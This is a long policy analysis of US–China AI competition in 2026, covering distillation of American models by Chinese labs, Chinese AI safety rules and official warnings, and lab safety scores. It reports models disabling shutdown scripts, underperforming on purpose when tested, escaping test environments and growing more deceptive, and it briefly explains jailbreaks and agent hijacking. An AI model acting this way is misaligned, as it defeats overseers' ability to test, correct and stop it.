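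By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese, so the open-model lag and the Chinese lag were nearly the same. The strict figure of 6 months is consistent with the lags of 5 to 8 months for record-setting Chinese models between January and May. A headline that puts open models 4 months behind and another that puts China 6 months behind may well describe the same models.

### How distillation works

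Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". Labs routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. A lab that owns the teacher can see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might assign 97% to Canberra and 2% to Sydney, and the student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities.

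An outsider with a paid account normally gets only the finished text. The student then trains to make that text as likely as possible, by minimising

loss = −Σ log p(next word | prompt and earlier words)

where p is the student's probability for the word that the teacher actually wrote. Averaged over enough answers, this loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so text alone would be enough in principle. But each answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so the outsider needs many more of them. scaling01 notes that "real" distillation technically requires access to the model itself. In the dispute between American and Chinese labs, people use the word for the text-only version too.

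That version has several stages, though a lab can use some without the others:

1. The lab writes many prompts about a skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, and keeps the good answers.
2. It tries to get the reasoning as well as the answer, because worked steps teach the student how to reach an answer.
3. It fine-tunes its own model on the collected examples.
4. It uses the teacher as a judge in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher marks each attempt against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

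AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small distillation project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to labs because they pay for an expensive query once and can train on the answer as often as they like.

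When the teacher model judges the student's answers instead of supplying answers to imitate, the student learns from its own attempts. A model can often recognise a good answer that it could not have written, so a student trained this way could in principle overtake its teacher on some tasks. A student that only imitates will probably level off near the teacher's performance.

An outsider who pays for access to a model does not get its weights, as a thief would, or the data and methods behind them. A student model trained on its answers learns only the skills that the questions covered, and it must already be strong, since a few million examples can't replace pretraining. AsiaOne's report says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers worried that, in the long term, developers who rely too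 much on distillation will end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

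DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for the second stage above. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, as in the fourth stage. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

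OpenAI and Google have made similar statements. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic noted in May that Google had publicly condemned distillation attacks.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to distill Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September it described five campaigns, and Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that Alibaba's was again by far the largest.

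| Date of accusation | Accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Five campaigns together | nearly 200 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba's part of these | 151 million |

The June and September figures for Alibaba may overlap, so they shouldn't be added. Some of the growth could also come from Anthropic getting better at detection.

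None of the three labs accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report on the accusations. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that in September, after US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry replied that the charge had no basis in fact or law.

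The regulators have a point about the technique, since distillation is not illegal and is common outside China. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, which forbid using Claude to train competing systems without permission. OpenAI has a similar rule, with some exceptions.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses and details attached to the requests, and that other companies saw the same actors in some cases. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic gains commercially if Washington acts on it. But Chinese researchers have described the basic practice in their own papers. In April 2025, an Alibaba team wrote that it had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. So it is safe to say that Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, but estimates of the scale depend mostly on Anthropic's own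 account.

### The crackdown

American labs responded first by making distillation harder. Anthropic built software to detect suspicious patterns, such as thousands of near-identical prompts spread over hundreds of accounts. It tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers most often abused, and shared its findings with other labs and cloud companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers, which is difficult because clear, complete answers are useful for both purposes.

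By May, Washington had followed with a White House memo on distillation attacks and a bill against them that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously. In November a new rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. This also affects distillation, because a lab needs chips to train on the outputs it has collected. The combined effect was severe enough that The Information titled an article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

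There is some evidence that defences against distillation work. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is one anonymous account of one model, and large training projects run late for many reasons. But the source is close to a Chinese lab and has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate how much the lab depended on American models.

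### How much of Chinese progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated how much distillation contributed. scaling01 thinks it accounts for some of the gains but that nobody outside the labs knows how much.

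The best way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare them. Even that would measure the effect on only one model at one lab. Arguments about Chinese progress as a whole mostly rely on indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence suggests that distillation accounts for a large share of K3's ability. K3 is strong in coding and agent work, which are among the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted, and weaker in expert mathematics and hacking, which are not. However, customers also pay for coding and agent work, and a computer can often check the results, which makes both well suited to ordinary reinforcement learning, so K3 might have had much the same strengths and weaknesses even if Moonshot had never used Claude.

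The timing of Chinese labs' gains is also ambiguous evidence of distillation. They have improved faster than American labs on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. scaling01 tried to use this speed-up to date the start of large-scale distillation but didn't put much weight on the result. Catching up may be easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which directions pay off. The index also tests visible skills that labs can train for directly, and focusing on the two fastest Chinese labs selects for those whose bets happened to succeed.

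Testimony from China supports Washington's view of distillation. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" Chinese labs depend on. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves labs from building their own data pipelines.

The number of exchanges a lab had with Claude doesn't match the quality of its models very well. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February and DeepSeek for about 1%, yet DeepSeek's R1 came within a few months of the frontier. Three labs are too few to establish a correlation, and DeepSeek may have drawn more on OpenAI's models. But if copying Claude were most of what it takes to build a strong model, MiniMax should have been well ahead.

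The amount of distilled data is also small compared with pretraining data. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 0.75 trillion tokens, or 2% of the 36 trillion it trained Qwen3-Max on. That share can still have a large effect, because distilled data goes mostly into the later stages of training, where far smaller amounts can matter. But it is small enough to mean that Chinese labs had to build the underlying models themselves.

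Chinese labs have clearly become good at reducing the computation their models need. Most of the leading Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only the relevant part of the model on each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, which cuts the arithmetic to about 3% of what a conventional model of that size would need. Luong credits Chinese labs with key advances that are now industry standards. The details Luong gives support a slightly more modest claim, since DeepSeek popularised large open models of this kind but did not invent the design. Still, making it work at that scale takes skill, and the labs published much of what they learned.

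Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is very uncertain. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, five months later. This could reflect good engineering or distillation, which lets developers avoid repeating work already done to train the teacher model.

A comparison with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is slightly more informative. OpenAI released it within two weeks of Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that both took nearly the same training compute. The Qwen model scored five points higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, the Qwen model is larger, and OpenAI may not have wanted to give away the strongest model it could make. OpenAI could learn from its own best models without restriction, but that advantage was not enough to put gpt-oss-120b ahead.

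Anthropic, which wants to stop both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls, forecasts that doing so could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The lead is now roughly 6 to 10 months, so by these figures stopping both would add roughly 2 to 18 months. This is only a rough ceiling for the effect of distillation, because it includes chip-control evasion and Anthropic does not separate the two. A reasonable guess is that distillation has cut the Chinese lag by a few months, and by more in coding and agent work than in mathematics or science. Without it, China would be further behind but still a serious competitor.

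### What a slower American frontier would change

If Chinese labs learn from American models, slowing frontier development in America should slow the Chinese labs too. The size of the effect depends on what American labs stop doing.

If American labs kept training new models but didn't release them, distillers would have only older models to learn from while the American frontier moved on. The real gap would then grow even if the gap between released models shrank. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests how much distillers value the latest release. Delaying release is the kind of slowdown that best preserves the American lead, but it does the least to slow the development of dangerous capabilities.

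Distillation would continue through a training pause because the existing models would stay on sale. Chinese labs were on course to match Claude Fable 5.2 only in the second half of 2027. Even if every American lab stopped training tomorrow, distillation would keep helping the Chinese labs for most of the time until then, so a short pause would hardly affect it. The gains would shrink as those labs got closer, and forecasters usually model them that way.

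Labs can change this by restricting access to the models they already sell. A pause would be safer if they got better at detecting distillers or offered their strongest models only to customers whose identity they had checked. Even then, Chinese labs would keep the answers they have already collected and could reuse them in new training runs. They could also keep building on each other's open weights. They have also learned from the leader's results what is possible, and they would keep that knowledge during a pause.

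Once Chinese models matched the American models on sale, Chinese developers would have to find further improvements themselves, probably more slowly. If they took the lead and kept publishing weights, American labs could download the world's best model and study it directly, which would give them far more than distillation has given China. But a leading lab has more to lose by publishing its weights, so American labs probably couldn't count on Chinese developers continuing to do so.

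## How seriously does the Chinese government treat the dangers of advanced AI?

Chinese officials now publicly acknowledge that advanced AI could escape human control, but the rules they enforce mostly cover political content and ordinary security. No Chinese law requires a lab to show that a powerful model is safe from catastrophic failure before training it or using it internally. American federal law doesn't require that either, which complicates the claim that a one-sided slowdown would give the lead to a less careful country.

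Part of the confusion comes from a single word. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that the Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials use it for at least three aims:

- Control of political content, which means keeping chatbots from spreading forbidden opinions and forged videos from causing unrest.
- Ordinary product and data security, such as preventing leaks of personal data, false answers and hacked systems.
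- Prevention of catastrophes, including loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons.

Success at one of these does little for the others. For example, training a model to avoid the subject of the 1989 Tiananmen protests won't stop it from breaking into a computer.

### What the rules require

| Instrument | What it requires | Who is in charge | Main aim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
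| Generative AI measures (2023) | Security assessment and registration before public launch | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Political content | In force |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | General network security; the new AI article puts no duties on developers | CAC, police and other regulators | Product and data security | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Nothing binding | National cybersecurity standards committee, guided by the CAC | All three | Version 3.0 followed the 2025 revision in September 2026 |
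| Guidelines on AI agents | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | CAC and other agencies | Product security, with some loss of control | Issued May 2026 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Nothing | No enforcement powers | Catastrophic risk | Launched February 2025 |
| National AI law | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Promised, not passed |

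The 2023 measures have the most force. They cover any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost every general-purpose chatbot. Before offering one to the Chinese public, a company must assess its security and file the results with the CAC. Officials test the model themselves, so the filing works much like a licence. By March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.

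The tests are mainly about speech. Under the 2024 technical document that set them out, a developer writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also writes at least 500 acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making it avoid politics altogether. The document also warned developers about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of this. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

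The measures also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. A lab could therefore train a dangerous model, and use it to help build the next one, without registering anything. This is a large gap, because the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training in 2026 happened during research and security testing, which a rule about public launches would not have covered.

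Recent enforcement has followed the same priorities. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), it intensified during the year because of rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models, but it targets problems like data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers), according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

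China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding the law's first article on AI. The article promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, along with better ethics rules and stronger monitoring of risks, but it places no obligations on developers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which would matter to a small company but hardly to Alibaba.

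CnAISDA is China's closest equivalent to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of universities, state research institutes and laboratories, and much of its work is representing Chinese experts abroad. It can't stop a release or order a company to hand over a model for testing.

The newest promise came on 3 November 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The agency also plans safety standards covering AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, found no timetable in any of them.

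Standards that cover development could close the gap for internal models, so this may be the most important item in the table, but there is reason for caution. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. The planning agency is also one of the two bodies Lee identifies as central to spreading AI through the economy, so it has a strong interest in a law that doesn't slow that spread.

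### How the official warnings have changed

The clearest sign of growing concern is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee has rewritten every September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the first two versions. In 2024 the committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, replicated, became self-aware and sought power. In 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

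TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that have already rewritten or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee also warns of agents that come up with a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

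In the preface, the committee, which works under China's internet regulator, writes that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. This is very close to the first reason Dario Amodei gave for pacing the frontier. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates the framework's release to 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Yet that month the Chinese foreign ministry publicly dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

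The committee draws a different conclusion from that premise. Its governing principles, which are not legally binding, call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and treat controlling risk as support for it. For catastrophic risks, they propose research into guidelines that everyone could agree on.

Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Lee asks whose control that would be, a fair question about a one-party state. In the framework, the phrase appears under preventing loss of control, next to a warning about agents that misbehave, so there at least it isn't a euphemism for censorship.

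### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), printed a stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival.

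*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also mentions that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. That reading would make the described mechanism less extreme, but the sentence about human survival is still hard to read as anything other than a reference to existential risk.

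The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials read it partly to learn which ideas they can safely repeat. An essay there doesn't change any rule or commit any ministry. This one appeared under the byline Qing Yuan, which names no leader or government body, and jacquesthibs cautions that some may take it as the journal's own view. Still, its publication means the editors considered the idea of AI threatening humanity acceptable for a Party audience. They evidently didn't regret that decision, since eleven days later Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reran the part of the essay that lists the dangers, with the warning intact.

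The idea was less new than the place where it appeared. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, had published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why superintelligence worries people around the world. One of the two speakers was Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The CAC's website had also already carried its commentary on human survival.

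The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan complains, as Amodei does, that technology keeps outpacing governance, and wants the two to advance together. But Qing Yuan would do this by speeding up governance, with better tools for detecting risks and tracing software flaws, and would leave industry room to experiment. The passage on keeping AI under human control repeats a formula from the September framework almost word for word. The essay suggests starting international cooperation with subjects like climate warnings and disaster relief because they are less sensitive, though someone who thought human survival was at stake in the next few years would probably start elsewhere.

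### Why sceptics discount the warnings

Lee, who works for an American think tank focused on technological competition with China, argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while in China the tension is between control and speed, because the Party wants AI everywhere in the economy but fears losing control of information and social order. In Lee's account, Chinese experts on frontier risk do serious work but have far less institutional power than the security services and the industrial ministries.

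Lee's best evidence is an essay of 13 September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with threats to political security, such as hostile forces using faked audio and video to stir up the public. A convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, similarly argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue agents.

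The frontier models Chen Yixin wrote about were mainly American. Reuters reports that the minister named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. If the danger is that a rival's model will break into Chinese power stations, the obvious response is to build a Chinese model that can find the vulnerabilities first, rather than hold back.

Safety language is also useful to Beijing in diplomacy. Both the *Qiushi* essay and the 2026 framework attack export controls, and the framework lists them as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) presents Chinese standards as "global public goods". Of the 78, 49 cover applications such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the report describes such standards as a way to get AI adopted at scale.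 The warnings can be sincere and still serve diplomacy. They are better evidence of what officials believe when they appear in domestic documents that place demands on Chinese companies, but few of the warnings appear in such documents.

### What supports a more favourable view

The strongest evidence in Beijing's favour is that it already has a system for controlling releases. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. If officials decided to test models for hacking ability or help with bioweapons, they could add those tests to a registration process that companies already go through, without having to create a regulator or persuade companies to accept one. The May 2026 guidelines for agents show how this might happen. In them, the CAC and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk, told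 developers to improve their ability to intervene when an agent misbehaves, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

Beijing can also stop a company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

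The Chinese state's power to shut down AI systems is real, but it can encourage complacency. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A shutdown works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system is still on machines the state can reach. The standards committee's examples include models that hid their abilities from testers and disabled their shutdown scripts. The committee also acknowledges that a developer can't repair every copy of an open-weight model, and an internet blackout in China wouldn't stop a copy running in another country.

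The sceptics are right about the current rules, since catastrophic risk appears throughout the guidance but almost nowhere in the binding duties. Those who think the government takes the danger seriously have a stronger case about the direction of change, because official descriptions of the danger have become more specific every year and come from the agencies that would have to act on it.

### How American federal law compares

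As written, Chinese AI law requires more than American law does. This is the relevant comparison for the argument about a slowdown, though sceptics of China often compare its laws with what a careful government ought to do.

| | China | United States, federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before a public launch | Required for most chatbots | Not required |
| Tests of political content | Required | None |
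| Tests for loss of control or weapons misuse | Not required | Not required |
| Safety approval for training a frontier model or using it internally | Not required | Not required |
| Power to stop a release | Broad and quick | Limited, through laws written for other purposes |

On 30 November, Amodei was still calling for a federal law on frontier AI, and the September accord with the White House is voluntary. CAISI tests models with the developers' cooperation and can't block them. California state law does require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

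The US government can also intervene, as it did when it temporarily restricted Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. It acted case by case, using powers meant for other purposes. An American company can challenge such an order in an independent court, which a Chinese company can't realistically do. American intervention is therefore slower, but companies have more protection from arbitrary decisions.

Chinese law therefore gives little support to the claim that China is less careful than the United States, at least if "careful" means legally obliged to prevent a catastrophe, because neither government imposes that obligation. American precautions are mostly voluntary measures by companies, so comparing the two countries' developers matters more than comparing their laws. Chinese law also shouldn't get too much credit in this comparison, because its registration system was built to police speech and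 may never be used for anything else.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Americans who argue against slowing down often assume that China's leaders want to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the United States does. Until recently, most specialists doubted this. The evidence is now more mixed, partly because the government and the labs seem to want different things.

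The government's main AI policy promotes adoption. Under the "AI+" initiative, the State Council wants use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of the instruments described above contains a comparable target for reducing catastrophic risk, and the initiative's headline targets include no date for matching or surpassing human intelligence. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every new result into a story about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts across the board.

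Resources may have shaped these views. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually through robots that learn from the physical world, while Silicon Valley expects an explosion driven by software. China has a deep robotics supply chain and too few advanced chips, and the United States has the reverse, so each side expects the future that suits its resources. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that Chinese views could change if chips became plentiful.

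Chinese labs sound more like their American rivals. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Moonshot says AGI is its goal too. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without people. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about this than most observers believe, but admits to being an outlier.

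jacquesthibs suggests a way to reconcile these signs, which is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. They expect systems as capable as people and don't yet plan around something far beyond that. If so, they would compete hard while worrying relatively little about losing control. Statements to investors are weak evidence in either direction, since a start-up that wants money has every reason to sound ambitious.

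The People's Liberation Army made "intelligentization", the spread of AI through its weapons and command systems, a formal objective in 2019, and Lee finds little in its public doctrine to suggest an interest in restraint. But this is mostly a policy of adopting AI, and a military can want AI in every drone without trying to build a superintelligence.

The evidence fits a government that mainly pursues adoption and a group of labs that increasingly pursue AGI with its approval. This is only mildly reassuring about a one-sided slowdown. The labs can close the gap without a national race to superintelligence, and Beijing has no reason to hold them back, because factories and hospitals need good models too. But a government that isn't already racing has less reason to respond to an American slowdown with a crash programme. The September warnings from the minister of state security support this,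 because the minister was alarmed by the power of the newest American models.

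## Are Chinese developers less careful than American ones?

On the public evidence, Chinese developers take fewer precautions than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they don't clearly do worse than xAI. These precautions are mostly voluntary, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' own documents. American companies publish far more of these documents than Chinese companies do.

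A careful developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and publishes the results. It makes the model hard to misuse, monitors the AI agents working inside the company, and protects the weights from theft. It lets outside evaluators check its work and writes down in advance what would make it stop.

### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers most of these points. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. The table gives overall scores, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and grades in four of the areas. It leaves out Mistral, a French company that came last.

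| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
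| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F |

The five American companies have an average grade of 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. The gap between two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is twice as large. The Chinese companies' grades are much closer together and differ by no more than the two countries' averages do.

The leading companies' grades matter more to the argument about a slowdown than the national average does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, about a grade and a half above the Chinese labs that might catch up with them. But none of the three got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

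The index probably exaggerates the national difference somewhat. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company took part in a voluntary scheme or endorsed a statement. One covers a reporting scheme run by the G7, which China doesn't belong to, and another covers a European code of practice. A third covers the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute briefed the experts on Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies tend to follow official standards while American ones write their own policies. The experts' feedback still described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

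### What each lab tests and discloses

The evidence behind the grades is more informative than the grades.

| | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests for dangerous abilities | Extensive | Extensive | Brief | None | None | None |
| Outside safety tests before release | Yes | Yes | None disclosed | None | None disclosed | None disclosed |
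| Public plan for monitoring internal use | Yes, in varying detail | Promises risk reports | None | None | None | None |
| Its own published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Technical safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | 46, 28 and 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The American tests can be elaborate. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to try to get Claude Opus 4.7 to help with known weapons. They found that it summarised published research well but was weak where a task needed a new approach. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included laboratory troubleshooting and attacks on simulated networks, and the company rated the model's biological and hacking abilities "High", one level below "Critical". Meta decided that Muse Spark, without safeguards, was a high risk for chemical and biological weapons, and added safeguards before release.

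xAI published much less about Grok 4.1. It ran some standard tests of biology, chemistry and hacking, assigned no risk level, and reported nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. Its own results showed an increase in deception and manipulation.

The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of dangerous abilities for DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find software vulnerabilities, but it presented the score as a measure of skill and drew no conclusion about risk. Zhipu also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release.

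Outside testing of American models has limits too. OpenAI gave evaluators up to three weeks with a model before release, but they finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely. That leaves out the period when an unreleased agent can first do damage inside the company or from its network. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use. None of the companies in the index had disclosed an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests.

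Weight security is the hardest point to compare. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights, so the institute does not grade it. It matters less for a lab that is about to publish a model's weights, but it still matters for Alibaba's closed models and for anything a lab has not yet released.

### Promises to stop

Written policies for stopping used to be the clearest difference between the leading American labs and everyone else. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have signed a Chinese set of safety commitments, but none has published a framework of its own. The American frameworks have become weaker, as the Future of Life Institute describes:

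- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. Its 2026 policy promises to delay only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- OpenAI says it would halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
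- Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" put development on hold, then that its response "may" include this. The current version has no such commitment.
- Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest threshold.

Two of these policies reflect the objection to a one-sided slowdown, since they bind the company less if a competitor catches up or behaves recklessly. If Chinese labs closed the gap, Anthropic's promise to delay would lapse under its own terms. So some of American labs' extra care depends on their being ahead.

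Still, a written promise is only a rough guide to what a company will do. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in the autumn of 2026, after these promises had been weakened. xAI's framework commits it to shutting down a system in an emergency, but reviewers found no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to its release decisions.

### How Chinese models did in CAISI's tests

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what each developer publishes. CAISI has run several on Chinese models, mostly to measure resistance to two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website, hoping the agent will follow them.

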